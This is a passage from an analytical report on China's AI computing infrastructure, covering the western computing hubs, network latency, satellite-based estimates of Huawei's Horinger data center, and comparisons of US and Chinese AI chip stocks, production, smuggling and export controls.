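Four of the hubs are near many users: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao, and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four (Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia) have fewer users but a cool climate and plenty of renewable energy. *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* (Jin, 2022) also counts Chengdu–Chongqing as western, which puts five of the eight hubs in the west.

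Inner Mongolia is well suited to data centers, partly because land there is cheap. Renewable power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

Distance adds delay, which limits the work that can move to remote data centers. The NDRC's *算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), the plan for the hubs, assigned the four remote hubs work that does not need a quick response, such as offline analysis and backup. It kept high-frequency trading, virtual reality and connected cars in city data centers, with a delay of at most 10 milliseconds (ms) each way. For video calls, telemedicine and AI inference (running a trained model), it allowed 20 ms.

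Officials have since become more open to moving AI work west. In a January 2024 interview, *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运*, the National Data Administration listed both training and inference among the jobs that can be done there. Securities trading and autonomous driving still had to stay near their users.

### What 2,000 kilometers does to a job

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal takes 20 ms to travel 2,000 km and back. Real networks are slower because cables bend and switches add delay. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with many data centers, is 240 km from Beijing, so the shortest possible round trip is 2.4 ms. The city's direct cables take 4.2 ms, according to Beijing Review's *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026).

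Much inference can tolerate far longer delays. The Hunan provincial government's *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026) describes an AI system at a hospital in Jingzhou that assesses a CT scan in just under ten seconds. A 20 ms round trip would add about 0.2 percent to that time.

Training is harder to split between distant sites, because the chips must exchange results at every step. Suppose a step takes ten seconds at one site. Splitting the work between two sites 2,000 km apart adds at least 10 ms, or 0.1 percent, if they exchange results once per step. It adds at least four seconds if they exchange results four times in each of a model's 100 layers.

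Bandwidth also limits training across distant sites. Each pair of fibers in the Ulanqab cables carries 8,000 gigabits, or 1 terabyte, a second. An Ascend 910C in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system can send 0.4 terabytes a second, so three of these chips could overload the pair. Developers therefore have to keep frequent exchanges within each site and merge results between sites only occasionally.

China activated the Future Network Test Facility in December 2025. It links 40 cities with about 55,000 km of fiber, spans 2,000 km and reportedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from the data-center services company Introl. If a training step takes ten seconds, 98 percent efficiency leaves 0.2 seconds for waiting, enough for 20 exchanges over the full distance if sending the data itself takes no time.

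The 98 percent figure is therefore possible for a job that rarely synchronizes or can send data while the chips keep calculating, but it is not plausible for training that exchanges results between distant cities in every layer. Introl's account is secondhand, and interpreting the figure would require the operators' own test results, including the type of job, the number of sites and the distance between them. Without those results, the figure is poor evidence that 40 cities can train a large model as one machine.

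### How the computing network works

The government also wants to connect the hubs into a "national integrated computing network", so that a customer in one province can use machines in another. The process has four parts:

1. Data centers register their capacity under common identifiers, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set out in its *算力互联互通行动计划*.
2. A monitoring platform collects data on where the machines are and how busy they are. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a test version.
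3. Scheduling software chooses a site for each job according to its urgency, budget and chip requirements. Remote surgery gets priority on the network, while film rendering can wait.
4. Operators sell computing time, including time on machines that would otherwise be idle. By September 2026 the national marketplace had more than 200 providers and 10,000 business users, according to Xinhua.

The first ten provinces connected their platforms to the national one in August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). A year later, more than 70 high-capacity routes linked the main hubs and regions. MIIT plans to connect the public capacity of leading computing companies by 2026 and most public capacity nationwide by 2028.

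So far the network can monitor far more computers than it can assign jobs to. In June 2026 the Pengcheng platform covered about 72 percent of China's AI computing capacity. But only 110,000 PFLOPS were available for scheduling at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was about 7 percent of the national total. Gao's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025) gave a figure of 96,000 PFLOPS.

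Part of the difficulty is that a program written for Nvidia's chips usually needs changes before it runs on Huawei's, so an idle Ascend cluster may be useless to a customer who needs a machine that day. Companies with busy data centers also have little reason to let an outside platform assign their work.

The NDRC said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in developing the network (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

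### Which targets China met

The NDRC and other agencies set several goals for the end of 2025. The hub and green-power targets below appear in a December 2023 plan, summarized in Global Times' *China aims to establish a comprehensive computing power infrastructure system by 2025* (2023). The NDRC's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024) repeats them and also covers rack use and energy efficiency. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued in October 2023, sets the delay target.

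| Target for the end of 2025 | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs get over 60% of new computing capacity | over 60% by August 2025 | yes |
| New data centers in hubs use over 80% green power | 85% in the Horinger New Area | unclear nationally |
| At least 60% of racks in use nationwide | about 76% in the Horinger New Area | unclear nationally |
| Average power usage effectiveness below 1.5 | 1.34 at ultra-large sites | unclear for all sites |
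| Delay between clusters at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum | local figures from Hubei | unclear |

China Daily (2025) reports that the head of the National Data Administration announced the result for the hubs. By March 2026 the hubs held more than 80 percent of all AI computing capacity. This is weaker evidence of a move west than it seems, because a new data center near Beijing or Shanghai can also count toward the hubs' share.

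It is also hard to judge how much green power data centers use. The 2024 plan encourages them to raise their renewable share by trading green power and certificates, so a center can report a high share while drawing coal power from the grid on a windless night. The figure for Horinger comes from Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), and the area has so much wind and sun that it is a poor guide to the other hubs.

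Power usage effectiveness is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so 1.34 means cooling and other equipment add 34 percent to the computers' use. The largest sites tend to be the most efficient, so the average for all data centers could be higher.

China Mobile's Hubei branch reports network delays of 1 ms within cities, 5 ms across the province and 10 ms between Wuhan and the eight hubs. These must be one-way figures, since Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is more than 1,100 km from Wuhan and light in fiber would take over 11 ms to make the round trip.

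### Estimating Horinger's computing power from space

Official totals reveal little about any single data center. Satellite images are an independent check, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues, and Epoch AI has used them to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describe the method:

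1. The analysts identified the cooling towers and chillers at each building and estimated how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so this gives a limit on the building's IT power, meaning the power its computers can use.
2. They excluded the campus's North zone, which has too little cooling for dense AI servers. The four finished buildings in the other two zones could support 286 megawatts (MW).
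3. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or colored "ghosts" around its fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving. Three of the four buildings were running by August 18, 2026.
4. They assumed that 76 percent of the racks were in use, the reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area. This put the three buildings at about 170 MW.
5. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the kinds of chips it had been selling four months earlier. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip with its share of the servers and network.
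6. They converted the chips into 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Epoch AI's timeline shows how quickly the campus has grown:

| Date | Building that starts operating | Total IT power | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projection) | 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

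The images cannot show which chips are inside, how many racks are full or whether the chips are doing useful work. Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier than the area average. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. They also calculate that Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all 910Cs sold, which is plausible. But the sales figures are Epoch AI's own estimates, and the analysts had already used them to choose the chip mix, so the calculation does not independently confirm the result.

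Horinger is still one of the largest AI data centers in China. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it: a site in Ulanqab run by the data-center company VNET, and Huawei's campus in Wuhu. The world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. Even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

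The 2028 projection depends on Building 6, the only new AI building under construction in August. It can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill 76 percent of that space with Ascend 950DTs. The building would raise the campus's power by 63 percent but its computing capacity in H100e by only 36 percent, partly because the H100e scale doesn't count the 950DT's speed with 4-bit numbers. One unconfirmed report mentions a second phase with up to 50 buildings in all.

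### Inner Mongolia's total and the Ulanqab boom

Inner Mongolia had 363,000 PFLOPS of computing capacity in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier, according to Xinhua. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the format *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) uses for the national total, the region would have about 367,000 H100e, and Huawei's three buildings at Horinger would provide about 22 percent of that. If officials counted 8-bit operations, the region would have half as many H100e and Horinger's share would be 44 percent.

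Much of the new construction is in Ulanqab, where Alibaba, Apple, Huawei and ByteDance have set up. In October, one development zone there had 22 computing projects under construction, with nearly 30,000 workers. The city's data centers used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and officials expect them to use 9 billion in 2026, an average of about 1 gigawatt. Water could become another constraint in this dry region, so local rules prohibit data centers from using groundwater for cooling. VNET uses reclaimed water instead.

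Some of the announced capacity has not been installed. The energy company Envision has finished a building in Ulanqab that it says can run 1 million AI chips and deliver at least 1 million PFLOPS, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). That capacity would be nearly three times Inner Mongolia's total in August. Filling the building with Ascend chips would take two thirds of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Envision's figure is probably the building's limit, and the number of chips inside could be much smaller.

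The same article reported in August that the AI lab DeepSeek had discussed a data center in Ulanqab but not committed to one, and was renting a limited amount of equipment from local providers. The reported plan for 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia would be much larger.

### Idle centers and domestic chips

China has struggled to fill its data centers before. In 2021, those in Zhongwei, Ningxia, were two-thirds idle, according to MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats*. The city is more than 1,200 km from Beijing, and corporate customers worried about delays, security and convenience.

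The AI boom then set off another wave of construction. By mid-2024, Chinese organizations had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). The projects in that report total more than 750 EFLOPS, seven times the official goal of 105 EFLOPS for 2025.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, acknowledged in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use varies widely between AI data centers, and singled out those built by local governments or state-owned investment platforms. Size is part of the reason. The institute says that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips, while smaller centers are suited to inference or to training and adapting smaller models. A local government that built a small center to attract a leading AI lab may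 therefore have one that doesn't meet the lab's needs.

The NDRC warned against blind investment in 2021. Under its 2024 plan, a city should in principle approve no new clusters or large data centers if less than half of the racks in its existing ones are in use after at least a year of operation. The response also includes the computing network, which lets operators offer idle machines to customers elsewhere.

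Neither measure guarantees that chips are busy. A rack full of servers that sit idle most of the day still counts as used. In June, 郑 and 牟 (2026) wrote in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* that even Hohhot, one of the more successful locations, had to improve its use of computing power and its scheduling across regions. Underused capacity can exist alongside a national shortage of AI chips, because a lab that needs 50,000 new chips in one place gains little from a few hundred old ones in each of many cities.

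Government policy also affects which chips the centers buy. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Published policy is vaguer, and the December 2023 plan called for core technologies to be basically "safe and reliable" by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). Chinese officials often use that phrase for technology under domestic control.

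A domestic-chip rule would give Huawei and its competitors guaranteed customers. It could also direct scarce chips to state-backed centers that use them badly, while private labs wait for deliveries.

### Can cheap electricity make up for weaker chips?

The extra electricity that Huawei's chips need at Horinger seems to cost little compared with building the campus. If the chips use 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same work, as they do in CloudMatrix 384, Nvidia hardware could provide the campus's computing capacity, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with about 70 MW instead of 170. At the local electricity price, the additional 100 MW costs about $46 million a year, excluding cooling. That is less than 1 percent of the campus's capital cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $6.4 billion.

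By the same calculation, cheap power saves little money. Doubling the electricity price would add less than $80 million to the yearly cost of running the computers at Horinger. China's more important advantage is that it can supply large amounts of power where developers want to build. Ulanqab officials say the land around one planned industrial park has room for 10 gigawatts of wind and solar power, enough to generate more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is over three times what the city's data centers are expected to use in 2026. However, wind and sunshine vary, and data centers run day and night, so the park will also need storage or power from the grid.

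Computing used 1.6 percent of China's electricity in 2025, and forecasters expect its share to reach about 6 percent during 2026–2030, according to Dialogue Earth. The 2025 share is uncertain, because *推动算力电力协同 提升数据中心绿电使用比例* (齐, 2025) cited a forecast of more than 4 percent for data centers that year. The two figures may cover different kinds of facilities.

Electricity also cannot replace missing chips. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output in 2026, and Epoch AI expects low performance per chip to become a larger part of the problem by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of this memory in 2026, and will get nine times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply that year, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

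## How much AI compute China has compared with the United States

The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to most counts from late 2026. Nobody has a full inventory of either country's chips, so analysts work from sales estimates, court documents, customs records or official Chinese totals, all of which are incomplete. The gap in new production is much wider than the gap in existing stock.

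### Chips that Chinese companies own

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total. To make these estimates, Epoch AI starts with the number of AI chips each designer has sold and divides them among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centers.

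The Chinese figure includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, so it omits those designed by Cambricon and other Chinese companies. It also leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Counting in H100e also undervalues some of the chips China bought. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with slow arithmetic to satisfy the export rules but fast memory, which makes it more useful for generating a model's answers than its H100e value would suggest. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025, but these purchases add only about 220,000 H100e to the count.

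### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought AI chips into China with computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (90 percent confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). Most of this computing power arrived in 2025.

One method counts chips allegedly diverted from lawful trade. Using indictments and news investigations, the analysts counted about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

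A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

1. Count three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the rest. That leaves about 190,000 H100e.
2. Take off 20 percent for false or exaggerated allegations, which leaves about 150,000.
3. Assume that only a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, and divide by 0.25. The result is about 600,000.

Epoch AI samples each of these inputs from a range thousands of times and gets a median of 530,000 H100e. The estimate depends most on the detection rate. In the simplified version, a rate of 10 percent gives 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80 percent gives 190,000. Epoch AI based its 25 percent rate partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

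The other method is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and journalists can find the sellers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells (roughly 200 to 12,000 a year), then adds about a fifth for chips that bypass the vendors. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range.

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e. That estimate built on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which also inspired Epoch AI's vendor model. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

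### Customs records and official totals

A count based on customs records puts the US share of AI computing power shipped since 2022 at about 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips. Customs data record where chips are shipped, not who owns them, so an American company's chips in Malaysia count toward Malaysia. Smugglers can also declare a false destination or describe the cargo as something else. Analysts estimate the chips China makes for itself separately because those chips never cross a border.

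An older survey of AI supercomputers, published by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues in 2025, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power it counted and China had 15 percent. The survey covered only a small part of the world's capacity and relied on what owners disclosed, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

China's government publishes its own total. In June 2025 it was 788 EFLOPS in FP16. Dividing by the H100's speed in that format gives:

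788,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS ≈ 800,000 H100e

Figures in the previous section imply a newer national total of nearly 1,600 EFLOPS, or 1.6 million H100e, since the 110 EFLOPS available for scheduling at the end of 2025 was about 7 percent of the total.

It's hard to explain how the total doubled in six months. If deliveries were even through the year, new Ascends and smuggled chips would have added about 550,000 H100e in that time, but the total rose by 800,000. Other Chinese designers may have supplied some of the difference, and officials may also have counted older machines they had previously missed.

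The official total probably includes old, slow chips that Epoch AI ignores, and it may include machines that are installed but not in use. If some operators reported 8-bit speeds as though they were 16-bit, that would double their reported capacity. But the total may omit smuggled chips, which companies have good reason not to register with the government.

### Do the counts agree?

Comparing the counts requires a figure for the world's total stock. Google's 5 million H100e is about a quarter of the total, which implies 20 million. Epoch AI also says that 660,000 H100e is roughly 3 percent of the total, which implies 22 million. The table uses 21 million.

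| Count | Date | China's H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned, without smuggling | end of 2025 | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| The same plus the smuggling median | end of 2025 | about 1.8 million | about 8% |
| Customs records | since 2022 | about 2.1 million | 10% |
| Official total | end of 2025 | about 1.6 million | about 8% |

Counting smuggled chips closes most of the gap between the ownership count and the customs share. Counting chips from Cambricon and other smaller Chinese designers would close a little more. Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, so these smaller designers might add 150,000 H100e, bringing the total to about 1.9 million, or 9 percent.

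The two methods match partly by luck. The second row would range from 7 to 13 percent across the low and high ends of the smuggling estimate. If the customs count misses most smuggled chips, the figures to compare are 5 percent and 10 percent, which differ by a factor of two.

Satellite images give another reason to doubt the totals. A stock of 1.9 million H100e would fill more than 20 campuses the size of Huawei's at Horinger, and Epoch AI's search found only two other sites in China likely to be as large. Either most of China's computing power is in much smaller data centers, or the totals are too high. The first explanation fits the hundreds of small projects that local governments and companies have built.

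The customs shares imply a ratio of about 7 to 1 between the two countries. The ownership count, with smuggled chips added, implies 8 or 9 to 1. Other recent figures are similar, though they may rest on some of the same data:

- The technology analyst Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's.
- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a ratio of 9 to 1.
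- The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, put the national ratio at about 8 to 1 in December 2026, and the ratio between each country's top five AI labs at 10 to 1.

If both IFP ratios are right, China's top labs have about four fifths as large a share of their country's computing power as American labs have of theirs.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips from cloud companies outside China. US rules generally allow this if the renters pass checks against sanctions lists and comply with limits on how they use the chips. Counts based on ownership assign rented chips to the cloud company, while counts based on customs data assign them to the country where they are located.

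King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that China will own less than 5 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026. Nobody knows how much China rents, but she estimates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent.

Suppose the United States owns 100 units of computing power and China owns 5. A 60 percent increase is 3 units, so China would need to rent only 3 percent of the American stock. China would then be using 8 units and the United States 97, and the ratio would fall from 20 to 1 to about 12 to 1. (King's starting ratio is higher than those above, at least partly because the usual ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips.)

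Whether to count rented chips depends on the question. They matter as much as owned chips for what a Chinese lab can train this year. But they are a poor basis for judging China's self-sufficiency, because the US government could cut off access to them by changing its rules, which it can't do to chips already in China.

### New production: Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that chips made in 2026 will provide 880,000 H100e from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and would be 6 percent if Huawei's were at the top of its confidence interval and Nvidia's at the bottom. Nvidia is making nearly a third more chips than it sold in 2025, and the new ones are much faster. The computing power of its 2026 output is probably greater than that of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025.

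China's share of the world's AI compute is therefore likely to fall in 2026, even though its own stock will grow quickly. If Huawei's rivals again make a fifth of the computing power China produces, and smugglers bring in as much as in 2025, China would have about 3.5 million H100e by the end of the year, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. But its share would drop from about 9 percent to under 8, even without counting the new chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

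An earlier IFP estimate was less favorable to Huawei. According to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, IFP expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. A B300 scores 3.4 times as high as an H100 under the US export rules, so the top of Huawei's range is about 540,000 H100e. Epoch AI's higher figure includes the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use ordinary memory instead of HBM.

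Epoch AI's projections for later years assume that Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM. On that basis, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million, giving Huawei a share of about 1 percent. This is not comparable with its 4 percent share for 2026, which also includes chips with foreign or ordinary memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's 2026 share would be about 0.5 percent, so its share would double by 2028.

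Huawei also looks stronger in memory bandwidth. The table gives Nvidia's advantage over Huawei as a multiple, again assuming Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. The third row is the first multiplied by the second, and the fifth is the first multiplied by the fourth.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
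| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. If the 2026 figure included every Ascend chip that Epoch AI expects, whatever its memory, Huawei would have between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's bandwidth. The size of the gap depends on the measure used, but it remains large.

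Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some analysts expect total capacity of only 1.4 million wafers a month. Even in the optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. If Nvidia keeps growing, Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of what Nvidia makes in 2030.

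The absolute amount would still be large. At the upper end, Huawei would make nearly as much computing power in one year as the whole world had at the end of 2025. If a dangerous or valuable use of AI needs a fixed amount of computing power, the controls may only delay China's access to it by some years.

### Do the export controls work?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the export controls work and should stay. Under assumptions it considered very generous, it calculated that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

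That forecast has held up well so far. Its figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 was double the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make fewer chips than the think tank assumed, but its estimate of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is nearly the same.

Export controls target Huawei's two main constraints, SMIC's manufacturing process and the supply of HBM. This is stronger evidence that the controls caused the compute gap than the gap's size, since Nvidia was far ahead before they began. Huawei got around the limits in 2025 by using foreign dies and memory, which suggests that it would have made more chips if it could have bought those parts freely.

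The controls on finished chips have been evaded more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

Jensen Huang was the best-known opponent of U.S. chip export controls until he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026 (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). In May 2025 he called export control "a failure" (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025). A year later he said that China had all the chips it needed and that Huawei was flourishing in Nvidia's absence and exporting its technology (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). Huang had a commercial interest in the question. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), in *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export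 Controls*, describes how he spent years cultivating governments in Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that Nvidia could keep selling to China.

Huang's claim that China has enough chips is hard to reconcile with the market, where Huawei can't meet demand and buyers have paid up to twice the original price for smuggled Nvidia chips. But he was talking partly about national security, and he may be right about that, because a military might need only a small part of a stock of nearly 2 million H100e.

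His claim about Huawei's position in China was better supported. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, because official Nvidia sales had stopped. Epoch AI thinks this could help Huawei in the long run, because Chinese labs that have to use Ascend chips will find faults in the software, Huawei can fix them, and better software will attract more users.

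However, while Huawei is short of memory, more customers can't increase its output much. If Nvidia returned to China, Huawei might lose some revenue and some of those software improvements, but it could probably still sell every chip it made. A million Nvidia H200s would add about 1 million H100e to China's stock, more than Huawei's total production in 2026. Beijing is partly responsible for Nvidia's absence, because it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume in July 2025.

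In 2025 Huang also said that China was "right behind us". *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) agreed that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but argued that major bottlenecks remained. Since then the performance gap between individual chips has been growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times now.

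Huawei would need about 46 million Ascend 950s to match the computing power that Nvidia is producing this year, but it will make about 1.5 million Ascends of all types. Critics of such comparisons argue that the capacity of a whole system matters more than the speed of one chip. This is a fair point about a single cluster, and Huawei's largest systems do outperform a rack of Nvidia's, but combining chips into larger systems doesn't raise the national total.

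A better argument against relying on export controls is that the United States' advantage in computing power has given it only a short lead in AI models. Dan Wang puts that lead at six to nine months, despite a sevenfold advantage in capacity. Parrack thinks the advantage will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers across its economy.

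Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. Pooling would have given a single Chinese project at most about 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 40 percent of what Google owned, though Google rents out part of its capacity to other companies.
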